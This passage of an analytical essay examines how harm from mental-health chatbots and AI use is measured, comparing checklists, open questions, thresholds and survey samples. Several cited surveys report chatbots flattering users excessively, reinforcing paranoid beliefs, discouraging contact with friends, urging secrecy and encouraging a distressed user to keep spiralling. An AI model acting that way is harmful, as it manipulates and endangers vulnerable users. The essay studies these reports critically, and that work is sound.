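The box was the only method that prompted patients to report. The published counts imply that between 41 and 56 people used one of the other three methods, so without the reports from the box the rate would have been between 4.1% and 5.6%. The box therefore appears to have roughly tripled the rate. Its real effect may have been smaller, because some people who typed into it might otherwise have sent an email, as Lukka and colleagues acknowledge. Patients chose how to report, so this was not an experiment.

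Effort probably also matters. Email and the menu form were both unprompted, but nearly four times as many people used email, even though the form was inside the game. Patients had already exchanged emails with the staff to arrange their first assessment, while the form shared a menu button with bug reports and technical support. Only four people telephoned, which meant talking to someone during office hours.

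Whether people are prompted to report, and how much effort reporting takes, are separate from the choice between an open question and a checklist. A checklist that people have to find in a menu could easily produce a lower rate than an open question that appears on the screen after every level. Repeated asking may also explain why the daily diary outdid the checklist in De Vries and colleagues' diabetes study.

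However, the game advised patients to stop playing if they had an adverse event, but the box for reporting one appeared only when they finished a level. Anyone who stopped partway through a level would have had to report the event through the menu, by email or by phone. The box may therefore have worked least well for the people who had the most to report.

### How chatbot trials look for harm

Many trials of digital treatments don't explain how they looked for harm. Munir, Dallison and colleagues (2026), in *How have contemporary studies evaluating self-help digital mental health interventions*, reviewed 37 studies of self-help programmes for young people. Twelve described how they assessed adverse events, and eight reported what they found. Only four did both, according to the review's table, and three of those tested versions of the same app, Spark. A trial of XiaoE, a chatbot for young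 adults with depression, did neither. Three studies implied that no adverse events had occurred but did not describe any attempt to find them.

Even researchers who look for adverse events may count different things. Eisner, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *Measurement of Adverse Events in Studies of Digital Health Interventions for Psychosis*, collected the written procedures that research teams follow. A British team counted distress as an adverse event only if the patient needed help from clinical services, and not if the trial's own staff could manage it. A Spanish team counted anything that was detrimental to a person's recovery or hindered the therapy, which could include distress that the British team would not count.

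The names of the methods can also be misleading. Eisner and colleagues put checklists and questionnaires in one category, but their example of a questionnaire is an open question, which asks whether the program had "any negative impact on your mental well-being and/or physical health" and, if so, what it was. A trial that reports using a questionnaire may therefore never have asked its participants about any specific harm.

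The definition problem is worse for generative chatbots, which compose their replies instead of choosing them from a script. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) found 21 studies of mental health chatbots of this kind. None defined an adverse event, and only two, the trials of Therabot and Woebot, had a formal process for monitoring adverse events.

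In the Therabot trial by Heinz and colleagues, clinicians supervised all of the chatbot's replies and stepped in 13 times when a reply was inappropriate, for example when it gave medical advice. Olisaeloka and colleagues present these replies as adverse events, and don't mention any question asking participants whether they had been harmed. But *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, a report on a different chatbot, describes the Therabot trial as having no adverse events. Both descriptions could be right if the first counts inappropriate replies and the second counts only harm to participants, but neither gives a harm rate. The trial also excluded people with suicidal thoughts, severe depression, mania or psychosis, so it can't show how the chatbot would affect them.

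The Woebot researchers looked for adverse events in participants' exchanges with the app and in session notes. They recorded four instances of undesired behaviour and no serious harm, according to Olisaeloka and colleagues. The trial's own report, *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health*, adds that after the trial the researchers reviewed all the text the chatbot had generated and found no failure of its technical safeguards. This review is useful evidence of how the chatbot behaved, but not of whether users were harmed.

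Other trials have relied on software that flags worrying messages from users. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, a pilot study of a generative chatbot, 8% of participants triggered an automated alert. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours and decided nobody needed to be contacted. The 8% is not a harm rate either, because a person may write about despair unrelated to the chatbot.

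*Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, a review of chatbots for depression and anxiety, found no reports of serious adverse events directly attributable to a chatbot. But many of the studies gave no information on adverse events, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence of safety. Alerts and conversation reviews would also miss anything users never typed, such as Marta's week of bad sleep.

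## What harm rates do surveys of AI users obtain with lists and ratings?

Most chatbot users are not in a trial, so researchers usually have to survey them to learn how often ordinary use goes wrong. The headline rates from the surveys below run from 3% to 67%. Every rate comes from a closed question, so open questions can't account for the low figures, as they could in drug research, where Bent and colleagues moved the rate from 14% to 77% by changing the question. The bigger problem is that researchers asked about different things: harm to the respondent, how an AI had behaved, or unpleasant material that a stranger might have made with AI.

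### Harm and bad behaviour in one questionnaire

In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey of 202 people who had used AI for emotional support, 3.0% reported frequent harm and 54.0% reported harm-facilitating behaviour by an AI. This is the largest gap between two rates from the same group of people, so differences between samples can't explain it.

Both questions were closed and their figures count different answers, so the 18-fold gap between the list and the general question is not clear evidence of the checklist effect. The 3.0% covers only the top two answers on a five-point scale, while the 54.0% includes people who said that an AI had "rarely" behaved in one of these ways. A woman whose chatbot once talked her out of ringing a friend, and who felt worse for it, would be counted in the 54.0% but probably not in the 3.0%.

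Varadarajan and colleagues don't publish how many people chose each answer to the general rating question, but the mean, 1.42 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (very often), implies that 18% to 36% of the sample found their interactions harmful at least rarely. This assumes that all 202 people gave a rating. If everyone had answered "never", the ratings would add up to 202, and a mean of 1.42 puts the total about 85 points higher. The six people who answered "often" or "very often" account for 18 to 24 of those points. The other 61 to 67 points come from people who answered "rarely" (one point each) or "sometimes" (two points each), so there were between 30 and 67 of them. Adding the six gives 36 to 73 people.

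With the same threshold on both questions, the rate from the list is therefore 1.5 to 3 times the rate from the general rating question, rather than 18 times. Part of the remaining difference arises because the list rate combines three behaviours. Of the respondents, 14.4% said an AI had discouraged them from talking with others or suggested keeping a secret, 28.2% said it had encouraged or normalised a harmful behaviour, and 46.0% said it had reinforced an ungrounded belief. The estimate for harm falls within the range of these three rates, so question format may not explain any of the difference.

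The 3.0% figure is also imprecise, since it represents six people out of 202 and has a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 6%. The definition of serious harm may also change within the paper, because 3.5% of participants reported both substantial benefit and substantial harm, which is more than the 3.0% who reported harm often or very often.

Even if the thresholds matched, one question would be about harm and the other about what the AI did. Varadarajan and colleagues asked people who had encountered each behaviour whether an AI should behave that way, and most said no. Of the 29 people whom an AI had discouraged from talking with others, 17 said it should not, six said it depended on the situation, and six said it should. Those last six count towards the 54.0%, but they probably did not all feel harmed.

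The list can miss harm as well. For one item, respondents report how often an AI "reinforced a belief of mine that was ungrounded, paranoid, or unrealistic", which they can do only if they have come to see the belief that way. If a man still thinks his neighbours are spying on him and his chatbot agrees, he would answer "never" and might well rate the conversations as helpful. The 46.0% therefore probably leaves out many people who are still in the middle of a delusion, for whom the item matters most.

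The 54.0% also depends on which behaviours the researchers counted as harm-facilitating. They left out excessive agreement, where the AI agreed with everything or told people what they wanted to hear. In this sample, 73.8% of people had experienced it, and it correlated more strongly with bad outcomes than any other behaviour on the list (0.39, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Including it would have raised the share of people who had experienced at least one harm-facilitating behaviour to 73.8% or more.

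### A list of harms reported as an average

Varadarajan and colleagues' questionnaire included something close to a checklist of harms. Participants rated how far they agreed that each of twelve things had happened during or after their conversations. Four of these were bad: feeling worse emotionally, feeling more alone, getting more stuck on certain thoughts or beliefs, and having stronger suicidal thoughts or urges to self-harm. The share of participants who agreed with at least one of the four would be a harm rate from a list. Because the same people also answered the general rating question, comparing their two rates would be a far better test of the formats than comparing 3.0% with 54.0%.

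The paper gives only a mean for the negative outcomes, about 1.8 out of 5, which is compatible with almost any harm rate. If every participant agreed with one of the four outcomes (4 points) and strongly disagreed with the other three (1 point each), the mean would be 1.75 and the harm rate 100%. If every answer was "disagree" or "strongly disagree", the mean could still be 1.8, but the harm rate would be zero. The researchers could calculate the rate from their data by counting the participants who agreed with at least one outcome.

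People who had had suicidal thoughts in the past year looked worse off than the others on both measures. They reported more harm-facilitating behaviour, by 0.57 standard deviations, and gave higher answers on the general rating question, by 0.42. The two groups reported about the same benefits. However, a group that was simply more willing to report problems would also look worse on both measures.

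Varadarajan and colleagues counted a person as having encountered a harm-facilitating behaviour if it happened at least once in a year, so people who used AI for support more often should have been more likely to encounter one. Yet the study found no detectable relationship with frequency of use (a correlation of 0.07). What people discuss with a chatbot may matter more than how often they use it, or people may differ in what they notice and are willing to report.

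### What the UK public has come across

*How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a survey of 3,513 UK residents, obtained a much higher figure. Its press release, *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025), reports that 67% had encountered "some form of AI-related harm at least a few times". The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, conducted the survey with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI.

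NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* has a much better sample than most surveys of AI users. In October and November 2024, the research organisation invited 5,650 members of a randomly recruited panel, and 62% took part. They included 222 people who answered by telephone, some of whom did not use the internet. Volunteers on paid survey sites, by contrast, already spend time online.

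The weakness is in what the 67% counts. People reported how often they had experienced four types of online harm "that may have been AI-generated":

- false information (61%)
- financial fraud or scams (58%)
- deepfake images or video clips, which are realistic fakes of people (58%)
- content that promotes violence, abuse or hate (39%)

None of these items is specifically about the respondent's own chatbot use. Scams, deepfakes and violent content usually come from other people through messages, social media and websites. False information could have come from a respondent's chatbot, but the item does not distinguish a chatbot's mistake from a made-up news story.

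Everyone in the survey answered these questions, whether or not they used AI. Only 40% had used a large language model, the type of system behind ChatGPT, for any of the tasks the researchers listed. Even if all of these users had encountered a harm, they would make up only 40 of the 67 percentage points. So at least two in five of the people counted in the 67% had not knowingly used a large language model for any of those tasks.

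For each of the four harms, at least 20% of respondents were unsure whether AI was involved. The body of the report reflects this uncertainty with the words "may have been", but the press release omits it and refers to "AI-related harm". Computer Weekly's *UK public expresses strong support for AI regulation* also omits it and states that most of the public have "experienced an AI-related harm".

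"Experienced" and "encountered" also don't separate exposure from harm, because someone who deletes a scam email has encountered fraud but lost nothing. *Behind the Deepfake* (2024), another UK survey, asked more narrowly about harmful deepfakes, and 15.8% of people reported exposure to them. The Ada Lovelace Institute's figure for deepfakes in general was 58%, although other differences between the two surveys may explain part of the gap. Most people in the narrower survey were not confident that they could detect a deepfake, so the number they have seen is uncertain, and the most convincing ones are the least likely to be reported.

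The four items in the Ada Lovelace Institute's list overlapped heavily. If people's answers to them had been independent, 96% would have reported at least one harm, but only 67% did. The other three items added only six points to the 61% who reported false information.

Differences in how people use the internet probably explain this overlap better than a habit of saying yes to everything, though that habit could account for some of it. Among 18- to 24-year-olds, 85% had encountered deepfakes and 81% false information. Among people aged 65 to 74, fraud was the most common harm, at 57%, with false information at 53%. A habit of saying yes would not explain why the most common harm differed by age.

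Men were more likely than women to report each of the harms. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests that some women may encounter fewer harms because they have cut back on sharing photos or opinions online, partly out of fear of becoming a target. If so, the lower rate among women is partly a result of harm and does not show that they are treated better online.

### Being targeted and being harmed

*Is the internet starting to feel less human?*, by the British polling and research company Public First, reports exposure and harm separately. It found that 55% of UK adults said they had received a message or call that they believed was AI-generated to trick them, and a third said they had encountered an AI scam in December. Only 6% said they had fallen victim to one. It isn't clear whether the 6% refers to December or to any time. If all the victims were among those who noticed a scam, only about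 18% of that group fell victim if the figure refers to December, or 11% if it refers to any time.

The 55% is more comparable to the Ada Lovelace Institute's figures, but the 6% is much closer to a harm rate. However, the 6% leaves out anyone who lost money without realising that AI was involved, or without realising that they had been cheated.

Public First also reports that 27% of adults said that they or someone they knew had lost money because of an online scam or misleading content that may have used AI. Including other people's losses can make the rate much higher. Suppose that 1% of adults had lost money in this way, that losses were spread at random, and that each respondent knew 30 people well enough to hear about their losses. The chance that the respondent or at least one of those 30 people had lost money would be 1 − 0.99³¹, or about 27%. Nobody knows how many acquaintances respondents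 had in mind, but the published figure is compatible with a very low rate of personal loss.

Tools for Humanity, a company that develops technology for proving that an online user is human, sponsored this research (Stanton, 2026, *Nearly two thirds (64%) say digital scams and fraud have increased*). The company has an obvious interest in high figures for AI fraud. That is a reason to prefer the narrowest of the three questions to the one that also covers respondents' friends, though it doesn't make the answers wrong.

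### Young adults who call themselves dependent

One study seems to reverse the usual pattern, with a general question identifying a problem that a list does not. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, surveyed 290 people in the United States aged 18 to 25 who used an AI chatbot at least once a week. They recruited them in the summer of 2025 through the paid-research website Prolific and a newsletter for interns. Participants described what AI dependence meant to them and were then asked whether they were dependent themselves. Seventy-four (26%) agreed somewhat or strongly that they were. Later in the questionnaire, all 290 rated statements from published scales that measure dependence on AI, problematic use and addiction.

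The 74 typically disagreed with most of these statements. Their median answer to "I rely too much on AI chatbots" was 2 on a four-point scale. For "I think I am emotionally dependent on AI chatbots", it was 1 on a five-point scale, the same as the median among people who did not consider themselves dependent. Of the dependence items that clearly separated the two groups, only the one about becoming fully absorbed while using a chatbot had a median on the "agree" side for the 74.

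The most likely explanation is that the participants understood "dependent" differently from the designers of the scales. In their own words, the young adults mostly described using chatbots often, saving effort and handing over their thinking. The scales draw largely on addiction research, so their items cover distress and loss of control. The questionnaire also included the example of people being "dependent" on glasses to see. Someone who depends on a chatbot in that sense could easily agree that they are dependent without thinking anything is wrong.

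Other answers fit this explanation. Compared with the rest of the sample, the 74 found chatbots more exciting and were keener to use them in their own jobs. Agreeing with the statement about relying "too much" means judging one's own reliance excessive, and at least half of the 74 did not agree. Varadarajan and colleagues saw something similar when they showed people short descriptions of AI use and asked how well each one fitted. Participants mostly recognised the reasons for using AI and the way the person used it, but rejected the parts about shame and dependence. The 26% is therefore a rate of self-described dependence, and quoting it as a harm rate would be misleading.

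Milton and colleagues conclude that existing scales don't match how young adults understand dependence. Their results support that, but don't show that the scales would identify fewer people than the direct question. A median of 2 on a four-point scale means that at least half of the group disagreed, so nearly half could still have agreed. Different people may also have agreed with different statements, and the paper doesn't report how many agreed with at least one. The same answers could therefore produce a low average score and a high rate, because a single strong "yes" barely raises a person's average, while a researcher using the items as a checklist would count that person as having a problem.

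The scale items and the direct question ranked people in roughly the same order. On the seven dependence items that separated the groups, people who agreed more strongly with the statement also tended to be more willing to call themselves dependent, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.50. The two measures differ mainly in where on the scale dependence begins, but also in what dependence means.

### The rates side by side

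The table gives the main rates and the choices behind them. "Lowest answer counted" is the mildest answer that counted toward the rate.

| Survey | Format | What people reported | Period | People asked | Lowest answer counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varadarajan and colleagues | General rating | Interactions "harmful, destabilizing, or worsening" | 12 months | 202 US adults with recent mental health concerns who used AI for emotional support | Often | 3.0% |
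| Varadarajan and colleagues | General rating | Same | 12 months | Same | Rarely | 18–36% (calculated from the mean) |
| Varadarajan and colleagues | List of AI behaviours | At least one of three harm-facilitating behaviours | 12 months | Same | Rarely | 54.0% |
| Varadarajan and colleagues | One item from that list | AI agreed with everything or said what the person wanted to hear | 12 months | Same | Rarely | 73.8% |
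| Ada Lovelace Institute | List of online harms | Fraud, deepfakes, false information, or violent or hateful content that "may have been AI-generated" | None given | 3,513 UK adults | A few times | 67% |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | List of online harms | Same | None given | Same | Many times | 39% |
| Public First | Closed question | A message or call they believed was AI-generated to trick them | None given | UK adults | Once | 55% |
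| Public First | Closed question | Falling victim to an AI scam | December or any time | UK adults | Once | 6% |
| Public First | Closed question | They or someone they know lost money to a scam or misleading content that may have used AI | None given | UK adults | Once | 27% |
| Milton and colleagues | General rating | Being dependent on AI chatbots | Present | 290 US weekly chatbot users aged 18 to 25 | Somewhat agree | 26% |
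| Milton and colleagues | One scale item | "I rely too much on AI chatbots" | Present | Same | No rate given | Median answer of the 74 was to disagree |

No two rows differ only in format. The cleanest comparisons are between rows that differ only in threshold, which has a large effect. Counting "rarely" and "sometimes" as well as "often" multiplies Varadarajan and colleagues' harm rate by 6 to 12. Counting only people who had encountered a harm many times cuts the Ada Lovelace Institute's figure from 67% to 39%. A gap between a general rating in one survey and a list in another therefore probably reflects differences in threshold and subject as much as any effect of the list.

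Unlike the checklists in drug trials, the lists in these surveys also require people to judge cause. On a symptom checklist, people report whether they slept badly, and the reason is considered later. Milton and colleagues' questionnaire includes the statement "I suffer from sleep deprivation due to excessive use of AI chatbots", so people have to decide what caused their poor sleep before they answer. The median answer was the lowest on the scale, even among the 74 who called themselves dependent. In the Danish symptom survey, which didn't require people to name a cause, a third of adults had been bothered by sleeplessness within two weeks.

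Naming the cause in the survey item excludes most of the sleeplessness that people would have had anyway, which is useful when there is no comparison group. But Marta would not report her week of bad sleep, even if late-night conversations had kept her awake, because she never connected the two.

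## What do AI users report when no harm is named to them?

The largest collection of open answers about AI comes from Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude. For one week in December 2025, it invited Claude users to be interviewed by a version of Claude, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, gives the results.

The interviewer asked what people would have AI do for them if they could wave a magic wand, and whether AI had ever taken a step towards that vision. It then asked whether AI could develop in ways "contrary to your vision or what you value". Between these questions, it made up follow-ups to suit each person. None of the main questions names a harm, and the last is about how AI might develop, so someone could answer it at length without mentioning that a chatbot had already hurt them.

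Claude also labelled each interview with every concern it found. People raised 2.3 concerns on average. Unreliability was the most common, coming up in 26.7% of interviews. Loss of skill or critical thinking, which Anthropic calls cognitive atrophy, came up in 16.3%, and damage to wellbeing, including loneliness and dependence on AI, in 11.2%. In 10.8% of interviews people worried that AI agrees too readily, and in 11.7% that it is too restricted. About 11% of people had no concerns.

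Anthropic also used Claude to look for five specific harms anywhere in each interview and to judge whether the person had seen each harm or only expected it.

| Harm | Raised it | Had seen it | Only expected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable answers that get in the way of good decisions | 37% | 29% | 8% |
| Time savings that turn out to be illusory | 18% | 17% | 1% |
| Loss of skill or critical thinking | 17% | 8% | 9% |
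| Emotional dependence | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Loss of work or income | 18% | 4% | 14% |

The "had seen it" column is the closest the study comes to a harm rate, but it can include people who only saw the harm happen to someone else. Teachers were the most likely to have seen a loss of skill (24%), and Anthropic presumes they saw it in their students. The main questions also didn't specify a time period or how severe a harm had to be.

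The 29% figure almost certainly understates how many people have had unreliable answers. The participants were active users, and it is hard to believe that the other 71% had never caught a chatbot in a mistake. More likely, many of them didn't think a mistake was worth raising in a conversation about their hopes for AI.

The 26.7% figure for unreliability covers answers to the question about unwelcome developments, while the 37% figure covers everything people said in the same interviews. Some of the extra mentions probably came earlier, when the interviewer asked whether AI had delivered on people's hopes. In response, 18.9% effectively said no, some of them because its output was inaccurate. The definitions of unreliability also differ slightly, so the gap isn't due only to which parts of the interviews Claude looked at. For loss of skill and for dependence, the two figures are within a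 percentage point of each other.

### How the interview may have shaped the answers

The invitation appeared as a pop-up inside Claude, only for people who had signed up at least two weeks earlier (Anthropic, 2025). Someone who had given up on Claude after a bad experience would probably never have seen it, just as patients who quit the online gambling treatment never reached its questionnaire. People with a grievance may have been more willing than others to spend 10 to 15 minutes on an interview, which would raise the rate of reported harm, but they had to still be using Claude to see the invitation.

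The order of the questions may have affected which harms people mentioned. By the time the interviewer asked about unwelcome developments, each person had spent several minutes describing what they wanted from AI, and the question referred back to that. Of all participants, 16% talked about the benefits of emotional support from AI, 12% talked about emotional dependence, and 22% talked about at least one, so about 6% talked about both. This means that more than a third of the people who talked about support also talked about dependence, compared with about 7% of everyone else.

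People who turn to AI for comfort may well know its dangers better than others do, but they had also just been discussing comfort, and dependence is the obvious danger to think of next. Anthropic argues that the interview's structure can't explain the whole pattern, because the link between benefit and harm was much stronger for some topics than for others (from 1.6 to 3.0 times what chance would produce). This assumes that the structure would affect every topic equally, but talk of emotional support may bring dependence to mind more readily than talk of earning money brings unemployment to mind.

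The effect of using an AI interviewer is harder to guess. Anthropic acknowledges that people who know an AI is questioning them about AI may answer differently than they would to a human. They might be politer about the technology, or franker because no person is listening. Anthropic explains on its help pages that staff may review answers flagged for breaking the usage rules. People who learned this from the privacy terms had a reason to leave out any harm they came to while breaking those rules.

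Follow-up questions could also affect what people report, because they give people more chances to remember something. The experiment in *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* compares a survey without follow-ups to versions in which an AI asks people to confirm or elaborate on their answers. The questions are about people's opinions on public issues, so even a clear result would be only indirect evidence about reports of harm.

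One participant published the whole conversation in a blog post, *anthropic research subject #80,508*. The interviewer began by asking the participant not to share anything private, "such as health details". Much later, it asked whether they had already experienced anything like the future they feared, in which AI overrides people's wishes. They replied "Not explicitly", and only later, when the interviewer asked if there was anything else, described turning to a chatbot while ill and stressed by work. The chatbot had encouraged them to "keep spiraling", and they spent several days in a bad mental state.

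That is an adverse event, and the participant blamed the chatbot for it, but it almost didn't come up in the interview. The interviewer had discouraged talk of health and had already offered to finish before it asked the question that led the participant to describe the episode. A checklist item about feeling worse after talking to a chatbot would probably have identified it sooner, unless the checklist covered only the past month, since the episode had happened a couple of years earlier. This is a single case, and nobody knows how many other participants had similar experiences they didn't mention.

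### People who came forward

The Human Line Project, a support group, has a form on its website for people who believe a chatbot has damaged their own or someone else's mental health. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (September 2026) analyses 185 accounts submitted through the form, 95 of them first-hand and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others. These reports are close to spontaneous because people sought out the form themselves, although they then answered questions about particular details. Clinicians judged that 102 accounts (55.1%) described delusions and 39 (21.1%) described a hospital admission.

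Neither percentage applies to chatbot users in general, because everyone who filled in the form was reporting harm. Estimating a rate for all users would require knowing how many people could have reported harm and what proportion of harmed people did. ChatGPT featured in 126 of the accounts and had about 900 million weekly users. That gives a rate of about one in seven million, which mostly reflects how few people have heard of the form. The researchers describe their findings as an early safety signal and say the findings don't indicate prevalence.

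Even the percentages within the sample are easy to misread. The clinicians distinguished between features an account did not mention and features it explicitly ruled out, but the published figures count only features they rated as present. For example, eight people (4.3%) had recovered and 30 still had symptoms, which leaves at least 147 accounts where the clinicians recorded neither. Treating 4.3% as the recovery rate would mean assuming that all of those people were still ill.

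Previous psychiatric diagnoses show how large this error can be. The clinicians found a previous diagnosis in 54.7% of the first-hand accounts but in only 8.9% of the second-hand ones. The second-hand form didn't ask about earlier diagnoses, so the second figure counts only people whose relatives or friends mentioned one. The combined figure of 32.4% is therefore too low by an unknown amount, and it doesn't mean that the other two-thirds had no psychiatric history.

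The second-hand form also had a list of harms to tick, which included anxiety but not depression. Anxiety appears in 11 of the second-hand accounts and depression in two, while each appears in ten of the first-hand accounts. The list may have steered people towards the harms on it, but the numbers are small, and a relative may find anxiety easier to notice than depression.

Isolation was also on the list, and the form had a separate question about it. It appears in 84.4% of second-hand accounts and 30.5% of first-hand ones, the largest gap in the study. The questions may explain some of this gap, but friends and relatives are also the people who notice when someone stops seeing them. They may also be more likely to report severe cases, and the researchers suggest that people experiencing a delusion may not recognise it. Loss of insight appears in 60.0% of second-hand accounts and 22.1% of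 first-hand ones. Four second-hand accounts described deaths by suicide, which the users themselves could not have reported.

Turning free text into counts adds errors. Pairs of experienced clinicians judged whether short accounts described a delusion, and they agreed on 70.8% of them before a third clinician settled disagreements. Their kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.52. Software that labels 80,508 interviews has to make many equally subtle judgements.

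### Cases in the news

News reports are even more selective, because someone must connect the harm with a chatbot and a journalist must then decide to cover it. Hudon (2026), in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, reviewed 71 articles about 36 cases. Of the 61 articles with a coded outcome, 35 (57.4%) were about a death by suicide. Hudon calls these 61 "cases" in the abstract, but there were only 36 cases, so the 57.4% is a share of articles, and a death covered in several articles could be counted several times.

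Severe cases also attract more coverage. Of the 45 articles with an entry for legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit, which gives reporters documents and named people. Milder harms, such as a week of bad sleep, rarely lead to lawsuits, so they are almost absent from this coverage. Among articles with known age and severity, 19 of the 21 about minors described a fatal outcome, compared with 17 of the 35 about adults aged 18 to 64.

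As with the web form, information is usually missing. Twelve of the 71 articles explicitly reported a history of mental health conditions, four implied one and eight denied it. The other 47 gave no usable information. The share of articles about someone with such a history could therefore be anywhere from 17%, counting only the explicit reports, to 89%, counting every article except the eight denials.

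Hudon says nobody can calculate a risk from these articles, because they have no denominator, but still concludes that severe psychiatric outcomes "appear rare". They may be, but a count of news stories can't show that, because it leaves out every case that never reached a reporter.

### Recruiting only people with a bad experience

Researchers can also predetermine the harm rate through their choice of participants. *From Lived Experience to Insight* (Chandra, Naik and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 283 people in the United States about the psychological risks of chatbots. Participants had to have experienced mental health problems and to have already suffered a negative psychological impact from using a chatbot. Of the 283, 279 (99%) described a usable example, but because of the screening, that figure doesn't measure how common such experiences are. The number of otherwise eligible people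 turned away because they hadn't had a bad experience would have been more informative, although most participants were paid about $10, which gave applicants an incentive to report one.

This was a sensible way to recruit because the researchers wanted to describe the kinds of harm that occur, but the study isn't evidence of how often they occur. The harms varied widely in severity. Of the 290 reported experiences, 141 (49%) had barely noticeable or no effects on daily life, while 19 (7%) significantly interfered with daily activities or prevented them.

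Participants first described the experience in their own words and then chose from lists of 15 AI behaviours and 12 psychological impacts. The free-text questions were not strictly open, because they asked about the last time the person "experienced negative psychological impacts" and a definition beside them mentioned stress, anxiety, depression and low self-esteem. Even so, participants seem to have described harms in their written answers that the lists lacked. Chandra and colleagues built a classification from the survey with 19 behaviours and 21 impacts, including physical harm, which was not among the 12 listed. Some of the additional categories may be finer divisions of the old ones.

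Free text may therefore be more useful for finding out what to ask than for estimating a rate. Varadarajan and colleagues used it this way, turning themes from Reddit posts into the closed questions in their survey.

### Has anyone tested the format directly?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that randomly assigned AI users to either an open question about harms they have experienced or a checklist. Any estimate of how much a checklist would raise the reported harm rate among AI users is therefore an inference from drug trials or from surveys that differ in much more than format.

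*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, April 2026) is the nearest experiment, but it is about imagined failures. The researchers recruited 960 US adults with an invitation that didn't mention failures or harms, to avoid attracting people with bad experiences. They randomly gave each person one of 24 situations, most involving a fictional chatbot called Waso. In one, the participant is cooking for a friend with a nut allergy and asks Waso for nut-free recipes. Half of the versions stopped there, and participants had to think of something that could go wrong. The other half also described a failure, here a recipe that includes a cereal containing nuts. Everyone then rated how likely the failure was and described a possible consequence.

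Naming the failure made little difference to the consequences people thought of. In the nut allergy example, both groups often mentioned bodily injury. The situation mattered more, since people foresaw quite different consequences when the same kind of failure happened to someone preparing a trivia quiz. But with only about 20 people for each version of each situation, the experiment could easily have missed moderate differences.

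People who had to imagine a failure mostly thought of poor-quality answers (27.8%) or made-up information (26.7%). They rarely mentioned malicious use or how companies collect data, although some of the situations were designed with those problems in mind. People who answer open questions about side effects also leave out much of what a researcher might have listed.

But the experiment measures perceived risk. A woman may think a chatbot is very likely to put nuts in a recipe even if it has never happened to her, and a man whose chatbot did so may put it down to bad luck. A checklist also has much less to add when the events are imaginary. People fail to report real events because they don't remember a particular week, don't connect a bad night with a chatbot or don't want to admit to something embarrassing, and none of this prevents them from imagining a failure.

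The two formats are hard to compare even as tests of perceived risk. People who imagined a failure rated the likelihood of their own example, presumably one that seemed plausible to them, while the others rated an example that the researchers had chosen. Li and colleagues report that participants considered most failures likely, whereas people in an earlier survey by Tolsdorf and colleagues considered most AI risks unlikely. Realistic situations may make risks easier to believe in, as Li and colleagues suggest, but the two surveys also asked about different things.

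Li and colleagues also asked about real experience. Their survey began with general questions about people's previous experiences with generative AI, but participants answered these before reading a situation, so the answers can't show an effect of format. After presenting the situation, they asked whether participants had encountered a similar one themselves. People who had read about the failure were being asked about something going wrong, while those who had read only the first part could say yes if they had ever asked a chatbot for a recipe. A difference between the two groups' answers would therefore not show whether naming a harm helps people report it.

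## How do chatbot users differ from people in drug trials?

Estimates of how much a checklist would raise the measured rate of harm among AI users rely on drug trials, so their accuracy depends on how closely chatbot users resemble trial participants. Someone in a trial takes a known dose of one drug, and staff who expect problems question them at fixed times. Chatbot users choose their chatbot and use it as much as they like, and usually nobody has recorded how they were sleeping before they started. Some of these differences should widen the gap between the rates found with open questions and with checklists, and others should narrow it.

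### No starting point and no known dose

In the trials behind *How experiences become data*, staff asked about illness at the first visit and again a few days later, so they could tell a new headache from an old one. Surveys of chatbot users usually ask once, often long after people started using AI. On a checklist, people will tick bad sleep they have had for ten years, but few would mention it in answer to an open question about a chatbot. The lack of a baseline should therefore widen the gap between checklist and open-question rates when researchers count events from any cause. The contrast with trials is smaller than this suggests, since few of the trials in Allen and colleagues' review made clear that the events were new or had got worse.

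Researchers can create a baseline and a comparison group for AI users by taking the product away. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. They measured participants' loneliness, then randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for two weeks or for one day. Loneliness fell by 0.1 standard deviations more in the two-week group. If the groups started equally lonely on average and scores follow a bell curve, a random member of the two-week group would be less lonely than a random member of the one-day group about 53% of the time, instead of 50%.

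Hardly anyone could notice such a small change in themselves, so participants probably wouldn't have reported it as a harm from AI, whether they were asked an open question or given a checklist. (Participants knew which group they were in, which may have influenced their answers.) A comparison group can reveal harms that people wouldn't report in either format, but it doesn't change the difference between the rates the two formats measure.

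A chatbot user's dose is also uncertain. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found that, among weekly ChatGPT users who had shared their chat histories, 76.5% used another AI service more than once a month. Using several products gives a person more chances of harm but makes it harder to say which product was responsible, so the effect on the gap is unclear. People also misjudge their own use. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) analysed the prompts of 52 people and found that they underestimated how often they had asked AI for judgements or decisions on personal matters.

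### Nobody is waiting for a report

The South African volunteers in *How experiences become data* spent days on a ward with the trial staff and came to see the trial's success as partly their own job, an attitude the researchers call "trial citizenship". The Tanzanian outpatients had come to get better, and some left it to the doctor to ask about anything that mattered. Chatbot users are more like the outpatients, but no doctor asks them follow-up questions.

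This difference should widen the gap between what open questions and checklists find, because people who wait for someone else to raise a problem will report little until they see a list. The gap may not widen by much, since even the committed South African volunteers left things out until they saw a checklist. One worried that reporting feeling weak after a tablet would give the researchers "the wrong impression".

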